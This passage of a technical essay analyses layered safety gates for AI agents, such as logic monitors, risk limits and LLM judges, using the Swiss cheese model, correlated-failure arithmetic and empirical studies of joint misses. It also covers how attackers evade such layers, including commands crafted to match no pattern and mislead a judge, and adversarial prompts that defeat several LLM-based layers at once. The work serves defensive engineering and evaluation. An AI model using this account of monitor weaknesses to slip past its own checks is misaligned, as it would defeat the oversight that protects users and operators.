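Switching achieved most of the safety of the conservative filter with less than half the computing time. In a wider comparison, the car used the conservative filter in only about 1–3% of steps. But switching doesn't guarantee that the next step will be good. Chang and colleagues note that it can't help if the car has already reached a state with no safe way out.

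Similarly, if the risk layer blocked two payments in a day, a payments gate could lower the CVaR limit from $1,000 to $200 until someone had investigated. RATION does the opposite by raising a threshold after each pause.

### Writing the risk limit into the formula

Instead of running two separate checks, designers can put the risk limit inside the temporal-logic formula. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced a logic for this purpose. Its basic statements can include "the CVaR of this quantity is at most $\gamma$" or "this condition holds with probability at least 90%", and the usual operators for time apply to them. The payment rules about permission and risk would become

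$$G(\text{revoked} \to G\,\neg\text{pay}) \;\wedge\; G(\text{pay} \to \text{CVaR}_{5\%}(\text{loss}) \le 1{,}000).$$

This formula gives the same decisions as two separate checks. A merged formula is more useful when the risk limit depends on past events. For example, the company could require a CVaR of at most $200 for a new supplier until someone has confirmed its bank details by phone:

$$(\text{pay} \to \text{CVaR}_{5\%}(\text{loss}) \le 200)\;W\;\text{confirmed}.$$

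Engineers can also often translate the formula into ordinary signal temporal logic, which lets them use existing tools. Suppose a robot must stay to the left of a wall with a probability of at least 90%, and the error in the wall's estimated position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre. Keeping the robot at least 1.3 metres to the left of the estimated position is enough, and a deterministic program can check that distance. The translation is sound, meaning that any movement that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original one.

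*Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2021) adds events that the system can't control, such as a sensor failure or a person asking for help. In one example, a robot must reach one area within five time units, keep the risk of hitting obstacles low, and go to another area within three time units whenever someone asks for help. The method treats the task as a game against the surroundings and checks in advance whether the robot can meet all these demands. This kind of check could reveal when two separate layers have requirements that are each reasonable but impossible to meet together.

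The main limitation is that the formula can't limit the overall risk of ever hitting an obstacle. As Lindemann and colleagues explain, it can only require the risk to be low at each moment, so small risks can add up, as they do for a series of payments. The translation also assumes that the probability distribution is known, so the 1.3-metre distance would be wrong if the errors were larger than expected.

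Merging the layers can also weaken a firm rule. A company might write that each payment needs either an approval or a CVaR below $200. A payment could then go through without approval because its CVaR was underestimated, which can't happen when the two checks have separate vetoes. The risk limit also becomes harder to recalibrate, because each change requires editing the formula and translating it again.

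### Choosing a fallback

Leaving an email unsent usually does no harm, but a moving car needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses braking as that backup. Braking works only below a certain speed, which depends on how far away the car's laser scanner is guaranteed to detect an obstacle.

The two financial systems have weaker fallbacks, because both break their own limits when those limits are hardest to meet. When no portfolio meets every limit, the system from Zarei and colleagues multiplies the loss limit by 1.25, then 1.5, then 2, while also loosening the limits on trading and volatility. It moves the money into cash and three relatively stable sectors only if this fails. Zhang's system exceeds its limits by as little as it can and logs the excess.

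Software agents can also undo some actions. Fokou's system saves files and other data before a destructive action so that it can restore them later. This works for a deleted file but not for an email that someone has read or a payment that the recipient has withdrawn.

A gate can also return a rejected proposal for revision before using the fallback. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the safety layer sends the car's planner the constraints it has broken and checks its second attempt. If the second attempt also fails, the car brakes. In simulations where the planner had missed an obstacle in its lane, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

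Letting an agent try again is safe when the check is sound, because the check will block a forbidden action however often the agent proposes it. Retries are riskier with a statistical check, since each new version of a forged invoice is another chance for the check to miss the forgery. A payments gate could therefore report which rule an action broke and allow another attempt, but send anything the risk layer blocks to a person.

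### Whether one layer can use the other's output

The risk layer can safely use facts from the logic monitor, such as the day's total. It is more dangerous for the monitor to rely on the risk layer's estimates, because an error in an estimate could then make both layers fail. For this reason, safety standards for vehicles and aircraft have traditionally kept information from unverified programs out of the safety layer.

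Bansal and colleagues show that this can make a system too cautious. Their safety layer detects obstacles with the laser scanner but can't determine which lane each one is in. When the learned system failed to detect an obstacle parked in the next lane, the safety layer usually braked, and the car completed only one of ten simulated runs. With lane positions from the learned system, the safety layer slowed the car gently instead, and the car completed seven of ten. The car had no collisions in either case.

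Whether sharing is acceptable depends on where the information comes from. The safety layer exists to catch failures in the learned obstacle detector. It can use lane positions because the obstacle detector and the lane detector don't use each other's output, so the safety layer still has correct information if only the obstacle detector fails. But it must not use any learned program that supplies information to the obstacle detector, because one fault there could make both the obstacle detector and the safety layer fail.

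Sharing still increases the risk when both the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail. Suppose a lane fault has a 20% chance of causing an unsafe action directly and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and an unchecked obstacle fault has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action. When both faults occur, the formulas in the paper give a 20% chance of an unsafe action if the safety layer ignores the lane positions, 40% if it uses them, and 60% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because a car with faulty lane detection is already outside the conditions their guarantee covers.

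The definition of independence is also narrow, because it requires that neither detector depends on the other but allows both to depend on the same source. In the experiment, both detectors were part of one neural network and used the same cameras and laser scanner, so a single fault could affect both. The tests assumed that the sensors worked and the lane positions were correct, so they didn't measure how often such faults would occur.

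In the payment example, the logic monitor should get each recipient and amount from the payment instruction itself, not from the agent's description of it. Otherwise, the monitor would depend on the agent it is supposed to check.

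## Why two layers should be safer than one

A second layer makes the gate safer only if it stops harmful actions that the other layer allows. People usually expect this because of the Swiss cheese model, which describes how accidents happen in hospitals, aircraft and power stations. The model is qualitative, so it can't be used to calculate how much safer the gate becomes.

### Reason's Swiss cheese model

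Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argued that hospitals should spend less effort blaming whoever made a mistake and more effort finding out why the hospital's defences failed to stop it. He compared each defence, such as an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are its weaknesses, and they are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one slice normally causes no harm, because another slice is solid at that point. Harm usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

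Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and broken rules by people in direct contact with the patient or machine, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build into a system, often years before an accident. In the payment example, a clerk who types the wrong amount commits an active failure. A latent condition might be the lack of a rule about suppliers who change their bank details.

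The slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model came from nuclear engineering, where designers protect a reactor with several successive barriers, a practice called defence in depth. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) report in *Good and bad reasons* that the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a set of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, suggested the comparison with cheese a few years later.

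Writers on AI safety have adopted the Swiss cheese model and its principle of layered defence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" and noted that this approach is sometimes called the Swiss cheese model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, drew a version with four slices: training, safeguards on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to recover from harm. They wrote that every current technique is flawed but layering can give much stronger protection. They also reported that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when allowed ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls defence in depth a core principle and notes that attackers still succeed at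 a high rate.

Most of those slices are unlike the layers of a gate. A watermark, for example, can help someone trace a forged document but can't stop a payment. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an architecture closer to a gate, in which guardrails at several stages of a software agent's work can apply to its goals, plans or tools.

### How often both layers miss

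Let $p_1$ be the logic monitor's miss rate and $p_2$ the risk layer's. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, the joint miss rate is

$$P(\text{joint miss}) = p_1 p_2.$$

If two layers fail independently and each misses 5% of harmful actions, both will miss 0.25% of them, or one in 400. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions, in which case using all ten is no safer than using one.

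Without an assumption about independence, the two miss rates determine only a range:

$$\max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{joint miss}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, p_2).$$

The joint miss rate can't exceed either layer's own miss rate, because every joint miss is also a miss by each layer. Its lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates add up to more than 100%. If one layer misses 60% of harmful actions and the other misses 70%, for example, both must miss at least 30%. For two layers that each miss 5%, the joint miss rate can be anything from zero to 5%. Adding a veto therefore never lets more of a fixed set of harmful actions through, but the separate miss rates don't guarantee that fewer will get through.

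The correlation between the misses, $\rho$, determines where in the range the gate falls:

$$P(\text{joint miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each layer has a 5% miss rate, their joint miss rate is 0.25% plus 4.75% times $\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 0.73%, nearly three times what it would be if the misses were independent.

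One source of correlation is a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes both layers miss. Suppose the company has already paid $5,000 today when the agent proposes payment B, the $9,000 payment with a 3% chance of total loss. The monitor should block it because the day's total would reach $14,000, and the risk layer should block it because its CVaR is $5,400. But if a faulty program records the amount as $900, the monitor calculates a total of $5,900 and the risk layer calculates a CVaR of $540. Both calculations are correct for the recorded amount, so both layers allow the payment.

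Let $c$ be the probability of such a shared fault, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the miss rates when it does not occur. If the remaining misses are independent,

$$P(\text{joint miss}) = c + (1-c)\,q_1 q_2.$$

If $c$ is 0.25%, the shared fault keeps the joint miss rate at or above 0.25%, however good the layers are in other respects. A third layer that reads the same wrong amount would not lower this minimum.

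Engineers often describe common causes with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also bring down the rest of its group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on the reliability of redundant systems, gives typical values of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. Its scenarios use 5% for a realistic system, 20% for a poorly separated one and 50% for one under stress. Applied to two layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions, these values give:

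| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.48% |
| 10% | 0.70% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| All | 5% |

A beta factor of only 5% nearly doubles the joint miss rate. Typical beta factors are for equipment, and there is no particular reason to expect them to hold for a logic monitor and a statistical risk estimate. The paper adds that beta factors are larger when components share an environment, design or maintenance, as the two layers of a gate often would.

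Measuring the shared part is difficult because joint failures are rare. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually have a lot of data on single-component failures but much less on joint failures. At a joint miss rate of 0.48%, a company would need about 2,100 harmful proposals to expect ten joint misses. It would also have to discover that those ten were harmful even though both layers had allowed them.

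### Redundant and complementary layers

The calculations so far assume that each layer can detect any kind of harmful action, though it may miss some. Such layers are redundant, since each provides a second chance to catch what the other missed. Two layers can also be complementary, with each detecting kinds of harm that the other cannot. The Swiss cheese model blurs this difference because it represents both occasional misses and undetectable kinds of harm as holes.

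The two layers in the payment example are mostly complementary. Suppose an attacker makes the agent propose 100 harmful payments, divided as in the table below. The numbers are invented. Each layer catches 95% of the payments it can detect, and the layers miss independently on payments that both can detect.

| Which layer can detect the harm | Example | Proposals | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
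| Logic monitor only | $50 to a genuine supplier after revocation | 60 | 3 |
| Risk layer only | $9,000 on a forged invoice, within the daily limit | 25 | 1.25 |
| Both | $9,000 on a forged invoice, over the daily limit | 10 | 0.025 |
| Neither | $900 on a forged invoice, within the daily limit | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 9.275 |

About 9.3% of the harmful payments get through. The $900 invoice is among them because it is too small to exceed the $1,000 CVaR limit. The monitor's 5% failure rate represents failures caused by wrong records and bugs.

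The share of payments that get through is 37 times the 0.25% that someone might expect from multiplying 5% by 5%, knowing only that each layer "catches 95%". That multiplication is correct for the ten payments that both layers can detect, but the other 90 have at most one layer protecting them.

Multiplying the layers' overall miss rates errs in the other direction. The monitor catches 95% of 70 payments, so it misses 33.5 of the 100. The risk layer catches 95% of 35, so it misses 66.75. The product of the two miss rates is about 22%, more than double the true figure. The layers do better than independent ones would because the risk layer can detect most of the payments that the monitor misses. The correlation between their misses is about −0.59.

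The correct calculation uses the risk layer's miss rate on the payments that the monitor has already allowed:

$$P(\text{joint miss}) = p_1 \times P(\text{risk layer misses} \mid \text{monitor misses}).$$

The risk layer misses 67% of all harmful payments, but only 28% of those that get past the monitor. Since 33.5% of harmful payments get past the monitor, the two layers together again miss about 9.3%. A company choosing a risk layer should therefore test it on harmful actions that its monitor allows, because a general test set would make this risk layer look much less useful than it is behind the monitor.

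It could also lead the company to buy the wrong product. Suppose the company could instead buy a second rule checker, written by a different team, that detects the same 70 payments as the monitor and catches 95% of them. It misses only 33.5% of harmful payments, half as many as the risk layer. But a gate made of two such checkers would let through about 30%, because neither could detect the remaining 30 payments. The risk layer is therefore a much better addition to the monitor, even though it misses more payments on its own. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that an AI alignment technique that fails in different conditions from the rest is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

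Dividing the payments into groups also shows where further work would help. If both layers caught 99% of what they could detect instead of 95%, the share getting through would fall from 9.3% to 5.9%. If the company instead left both layers as they were and added a rule that could detect four of the five payments that neither layer can detect now, the share would fall to 5.5%. Making the layers more independent would achieve almost nothing, because even if they always failed together on the ten payments they can both detect, the share would rise only from 9.3% to 9.75%.

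In a real system, nobody knows how many kinds of harm both layers miss. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel in September 2008. The flow was well above the worst case an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. The laboratory then revised both the analysis and the protection based on it. A payments company could learn about its gaps the same way, but only after losing money.

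### Checks that become possible at different times

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give another reason for having several layers, which is that the facts needed to judge an action arrive at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The robot's safety depends on three checks:

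- Before the robot looks at its surroundings, a user layer compares the plan with the request and the home's policies. It would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
- Once sensor data arrive, an operational layer checks whether the robot is certified to act in these surroundings. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there.
- While the robot moves, a functional layer controls its speed and force. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

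To show that one early check can't replace all three, Bensalem and colleagues compare runs that look the same to the checker. Suppose the robot has the same plan on two days, but a procedure is under way in Room 15 on only one. A checker given only the plan must return the same verdict for both, so it is wrong on one. The same reasoning applies to a checker given the surroundings only at the start, if two days begin identically but a resident later steps out on only one.

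A single program could make all three checks, but only in sequence, as the information arrived. Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as three layers with hidden boundaries, and nobody could certify those layers separately.

The comparison of runs proves that the robot needs checks at three different times, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. The case for separate components rests on wanting to audit each one alone, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the timing. Timing also doesn't explain why a payments gate should have both rules and a risk limit, since both layers check a payment at almost the same moment. They are separate because the rules check recorded facts and the risk limit estimates unrecorded ones. Timing does support repeating a check when better information arrives, for example after someone has phoned the supplier.

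Bensalem and colleagues also calculate how safe the layers are together, and correlation has the opposite effect in their model from its effect on redundant layers. A run of the robot is safe only if all three layers do their jobs, because each one covers a danger that the others don't. The chance of harm is therefore the chance that at least one layer fails. For two layers,

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = p_1 + p_2 - P(\text{both fail}).$$

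If the failures overlap more, fewer runs contain a failure at all.

The payment example can show both cases. Suppose an attack produces two payments, one after revocation that only the monitor can catch and one on a forged invoice that only the risk layer can catch. The company loses money if either gets through. Another attack produces a single payment that both layers can catch, so the company loses money only if both miss it. Each layer misses 5% of what it can detect:

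| When the layers fail | Chance of a loss from two payments, one layer each | Chance of a loss from one payment, both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 10% | 0% |
| Independently | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

If the failures are positively correlated, assuming independence overstates the chance of a loss for the pair of payments, which is really below 9.75%. For the single payment, the same assumption understates the chance of a loss by as much as a factor of 20, so a company that assumes independence needs to know which case it is in. The lower figure for the pair is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the layers always fail together, every loss involves both payments, although losses are half as frequent as when the layers never fail together.

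The paper's numerical example gives the three layers success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, which are illustrative rather than measured. Whatever the correlation, all three succeed in at least

$$95\% + 90\% + 92\% - 200\% = 77\%$$

of runs. If the successes were independent, the figure would be 78.7%. It could be higher if the early layer removed plans that would have caused trouble later. With success rates of 94% and 96% for the later layers on the plans that remain, the product is 85.7%.

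One of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the overlap between each pair of layers' failures to the 77% and treats the result as a lower limit on safety. With an overlap of 2% for each pair, the formula gives 83%, but the exact calculation in the same table gives 82.6%. The formula is too high because it counts a run in which all three layers fail as safe. Adding only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower limit, which is 81% here. The problem doesn't affect a two-layer gate, which has only one overlap to add.

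### Criticisms of the metaphors

The engineer Nancy Leveson regards the Swiss cheese model as obsolete. Larouzee and Le Coze quote her view that it repeats the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next, and that it assumes the barriers are independent and their holes line up partly at random. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both models as chains of events.

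In his article, Reason doesn't assume that defences fail independently. Latent conditions come from decisions high up in an organisation and can weaken several defences. His example of an active failure is also a common cause, because the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another. But the picture is better known than the article, and readers can easily assume its holes are unrelated. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, summarised the model as holes that open and close at random, with harm following when they align by chance. Leveson's criticism therefore applies more fairly to how people use the picture than to what Reason wrote.

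Designers can respond to the objection by looking for shared causes of failure and removing them. Bensalem and colleagues warn that if several layers use the same language model, one adversarial prompt may defeat them all. They recommend basing at least one layer on something else, such as a model of the robot's physics. Using two different language models helps less, because leading models share much of their training data and would still be judging the same plan. A temporal-logic monitor has an advantage because it can enforce its rules without a language model, though it may still read the same faulty records as the risk layer. Layers built separately can also fail together. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

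Chance describes fraud poorly, because a criminal can keep sending forged invoices and learn from each refusal. A low joint miss rate on ordinary examples therefore doesn't show how the gate will perform against someone who is looking for invoices that both layers miss.

Other critics object that the picture is static. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker argue that accidents arise from interactions between parts of a system, so strengthening each barrier separately may not make the whole system safe. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement model, makes the same objection but acknowledges that use of Reason's version is still growing because it is clear and memorable.

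In reply, Larouzee and Le Coze point out that the critics concentrate on the simplified drawing from 2000. Reason's holes move, and a version he published in 1995 had double-headed arrows to represent feedback. This answers only part of the objection, because a hole can move without responding to anything in the other slices. In a real gate, the layers can affect each other through the people who run them. Suppose a company has one layer that misses 5% of harmful actions. Its staff add a second, feel safer, and loosen both to reduce false blocks, until each misses 20%. If the misses are independent, the two layers together miss 4%, only slightly less than the original 5%. If the correlation between misses is above about 0.06, the gate misses more than the original layer did.

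Critics also find the model too vague to apply, since it doesn't explain what a slice or a hole is in a particular workplace. Reason accepted a version of this criticism, saying that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it as a refutable scientific model. For a gate, these terms are easy to define. A slice is a layer, and a hole is a harmful action that the layer allows. Engineers can count those actions in tests.

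The word "guardrail" has a similar problem. In *New white paper* (2024), which announces a report on AI guardrails, the University of York questions whether the idea is too simplistic and suggests drawing on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. A road guardrail stands at a visible edge and works the same way for every car, whereas a payments gate has to determine where the edge is and can be wrong about it.

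The word does little damage if designers also state which harms a layer can detect, what information it uses, and what happens when it blocks an action. Safety engineering also makes a useful distinction, explained by Sakharov, between preventive barriers, which make a harmful event less likely, and mitigative barriers, which limit the damage once it has begun. Both layers of the payments gate are preventive. A bank that holds each payment for 24 hours, during which the company can cancel it, adds a mitigative barrier. The delay could save the money even if neither layer could detect a forged invoice, provided someone noticed the forgery in time.

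## Do rule layers and statistical layers fail independently?

A set of rules and a language model seem to miss mostly different harmful actions, while two language models miss many of the same ones. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared these two pairings on 1,119 actions that a software agent might propose, such as shell commands and database queries. Each action was labeled allow, warn or block, and Yang measured misses on the 560 labeled block.

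The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns. It was deterministic, but it checked only the proposed action and not the history, so it was much simpler than a temporal-logic monitor. The second layer was an LLM judge rather than a calibrated risk limit. Yang used four judges, one using GPT-5.5 and the others using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Each judge read the action, rated it for five kinds of risk and returned a verdict.

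| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 of 560) | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku judge and Opus judge | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 of 560) | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Multiplying the miss rates of the rules and the Opus judge gives a figure close to the actual rate at which both miss a harmful action. The same calculation for the Haiku and Opus judges gives a figure almost five times too low. The Haiku judge alone misses fewer harmful actions than the rules do, but the two judges together let through four times as many as the rules and the Opus judge together.

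### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same miss rate, that would let through as much as the real ones do. For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the shared rate is their geometric mean, $g = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$, and the number of layers is

$$n = \frac{\ln P(\text{joint miss})}{\ln g}.$$

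If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, $n$ is 2 when they jointly miss 1% and 1 when they jointly miss 10%. For the pairs in the table,

$$n_{\text{rules, Opus}} = \frac{\ln 0.0125}{\ln 0.1188} = 2.06, \qquad n_{\text{Haiku, Opus}} = \frac{\ln 0.0518}{\ln 0.1054} = 1.32.$$

The other pairs gave similar results. The rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and any two judges to 1.21 to 1.57. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.79 layers. Using judges from different companies hardly helped either. Yang tested a fifth judge, running on a DeepSeek model, and its pairs with the other four were equivalent to 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

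Seven joint misses is a small number to base a conclusion on. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rules and the Opus judge runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what independence predicts. Yang also ran a test designed to show that the rules and each judge were close to independent, and no pair passed. So the study did not detect a correlation between rules and judges, but it did not rule one out either.

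The measure can also overstate the value of a layer. Suppose one layer misses 2% of harmful actions and a second misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The second layer adds nothing, but $g$ is 10% and $n$ is about 1.7. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible $n$ for each pair next to the measured $n$. For the two pairs in the table, these lowest values are 1.06 and 1.00, so the problem barely affects them.

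### Why similar components fail together

Software engineers had already found that separately made components share failures. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer, on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

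Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

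Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper concluded that independence did not hold for this program and that a system with several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicts, but it did not conclude that the method never works.

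Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents had written in three programming languages. More than one program failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the agents made the same mistake. When they needed the smallest circle containing three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

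Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of voting on 224 programming problems with code from twelve models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when a single model wrote all three.

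Components can share failures without copying each other or having a common fault, simply because some cases are harder than others. Let $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ be the probabilities that two layers miss a harmful action $x$, and suppose that for any particular action the misses are independent. Averaged over all harmful actions,

$$P(\text{joint miss}) = E[m_1]\,E[m_2] + \text{Cov}(m_1, m_2).$$

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses this formula for a model that writes code and another that checks it. The covariance is positive when the same actions are hard for both. Suppose that half of the actions are hard and that each layer misses 1% of easy actions and 19% of hard ones, or 10% overall. Independent layers would jointly miss 1% of actions. The layers jointly miss 1.81% if the same actions are hard for both, and 0.19% if the actions that are hard for one are easy for the other.

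Ghanem argues that deterministic checks can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover, because they don't share a language model's blind spots. Ghanem did not measure this effect, but Yang's results fit the argument.

Yang also estimated how much of the overlap between judges came from difficulty, using the other layers' mistakes to gauge how hard each action was. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers Yang used and how Yang counted misses. The rest could come from a weakness that the judges share or from difficulty that the estimate didn't capture. Two judges jointly missed disguised commands, such as encoded text, less often than other harmful actions, even though disguise was a plausible shared weakness.

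### How far the result extends

Yang tested the rules on three sets of actions. Developers tuned the rules on the first set and added more after finding gaps with the second. They did not use the third, held-out set to write the rules. It covers areas such as cloud permissions and software supply chains. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in the held-out set, compared with about 6% in each of the others.

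Yang's figures imply the following split for the rules and the Opus judge:

| Set | Harmful actions | Rules missed | Judge missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | 87 | 46 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Other two sets | 473 | 29 | 58 | 6 | 3.6 |
| All | 560 | 75 | 59 | 7 | 7.9 |

The combined result looks like independence partly because two effects cancel out. The rules did worst on the held-out set, where the judge did best, which reduced the number of actions that both layers missed. But within the two groups of actions, there were seven joint misses in total, compared with about four expected under independence. That excess could easily be chance. A company whose agent does only one kind of work should still not rely on the combined figure, because it would not benefit from the rules and the judge being weak on different sets.

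On the held-out set, the rules caught nothing that this judge had missed, yet the pair still scored 1.75 multiplication-equivalent layers. The measure can therefore give a pair a high score even when one layer adds nothing.

All three sets came from the project that developed the rules. Yang also tested the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky commands from RedCode, a benchmark that another team built. Every layer missed most of them. On a scale from 0 (the layers' misses overlap as much as possible) to 1 (the misses are independent), the rules paired with a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. A judge's misses still overlapped less with the rules' misses than with another judge's, but the rules and judges were only about halfway to independence.

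The results also depend on whether a verdict of "review", which sends an action to a person, counts as a catch or a miss. The RedCode scores count it as a miss, but most of the other figures so far count it as a catch. The GPT-5.5 judge returned it for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. The rules and this judge jointly missed two actions if review counts as a catch and ten if it counts as a miss. The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, but not the main comparison. The rules and the Opus judge jointly missed seven actions either way, while the Haiku and Opus judges jointly missed 29 with review as a catch and 35 with it as a miss. Nobody measured how often a human reviewer would have stopped the action.

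According to Yang's logs, the service answered nearly half of the batches for the Opus judge with an older version of the model, usually without warning. The rules showed no clear correlation with either version, but a company that doesn't log which model answered could be relying on measurements of a different model.

Nobody was trying to defeat the gate in these tests, so the joint miss rate of 1.3% doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them and includes text meant to mislead the judge.

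### Better rules that added nothing

Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. However, the improved rules caught no additional harmful actions when combined with any three of the judges. On the held-out set, the pack caught 17 actions that the old rules had missed, but all four judges had already caught every one of them.

The original rules had been much more useful. If "review" counts as a miss, they caught between 17 and 28 of the harmful actions that three judges let through, depending on which three. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13 of those actions. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, still caught two or three that the judges had let through. A layer's own miss rate was therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to a gate.

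*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an earlier paper on the same rules, suggests why the pack didn't help. It separates threats that a text pattern can recognise, such as a command that deletes every file, from threats that depend on an action's purpose or destination. For example, an engineer fixing a fault and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password. On the held-out set, which contains mainly the second kind of threat, the rules gave the right verdict for 48.1% of actions, while four judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The pack raised the rules' accuracy to 56% but did not improve it in the categories for databases, software supply chains and system monitoring.

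These scores rate each layer separately and include its decisions on acceptable actions, so they don't show how often both layers miss the same action. They also come from the same author and held-out set as the joint results, so they don't independently confirm those results.

Yang claims that rules cannot, "by construction", separate the harmful and harmless versions of such actions. This is true of rules that check only the action's text. A temporal-logic monitor also uses the history, so it can distinguish two identical payments if the company revoked permission between them. It could catch some harmful actions that both the text patterns and the judges in this study would miss, so its joint miss rate with a judge might be quite different.

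### Finding out which layer caught what

Summary figures for a layered defence may not show what each layer contributed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how misleading such figures can be in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, an audit of their own defence, CASCADE. CASCADE checks text for hidden instructions by matching rules, comparing the text with known examples and, optionally, querying a language model. It merges the rule and comparison scores into one decision, so a rule match does not automatically block the text.

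The test set had 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. The rule engine alone caught 61% of the malicious texts and the full system caught 95%, but the 34-point difference cannot all be credited to the other layers, because the individual records show that the full system used a different rule engine. That engine caught 84% of the malicious texts by itself and also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

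The later layers caught 468 malicious texts that the rule engine had missed, but they also cleared 77 that it had correctly flagged. If the later layers had been unable to override the rule engine's flags, those 77 would have stayed blocked, but so would 750 harmless texts. These counts can't show whether the layers fail independently, because the later layers used the rule engine's output.

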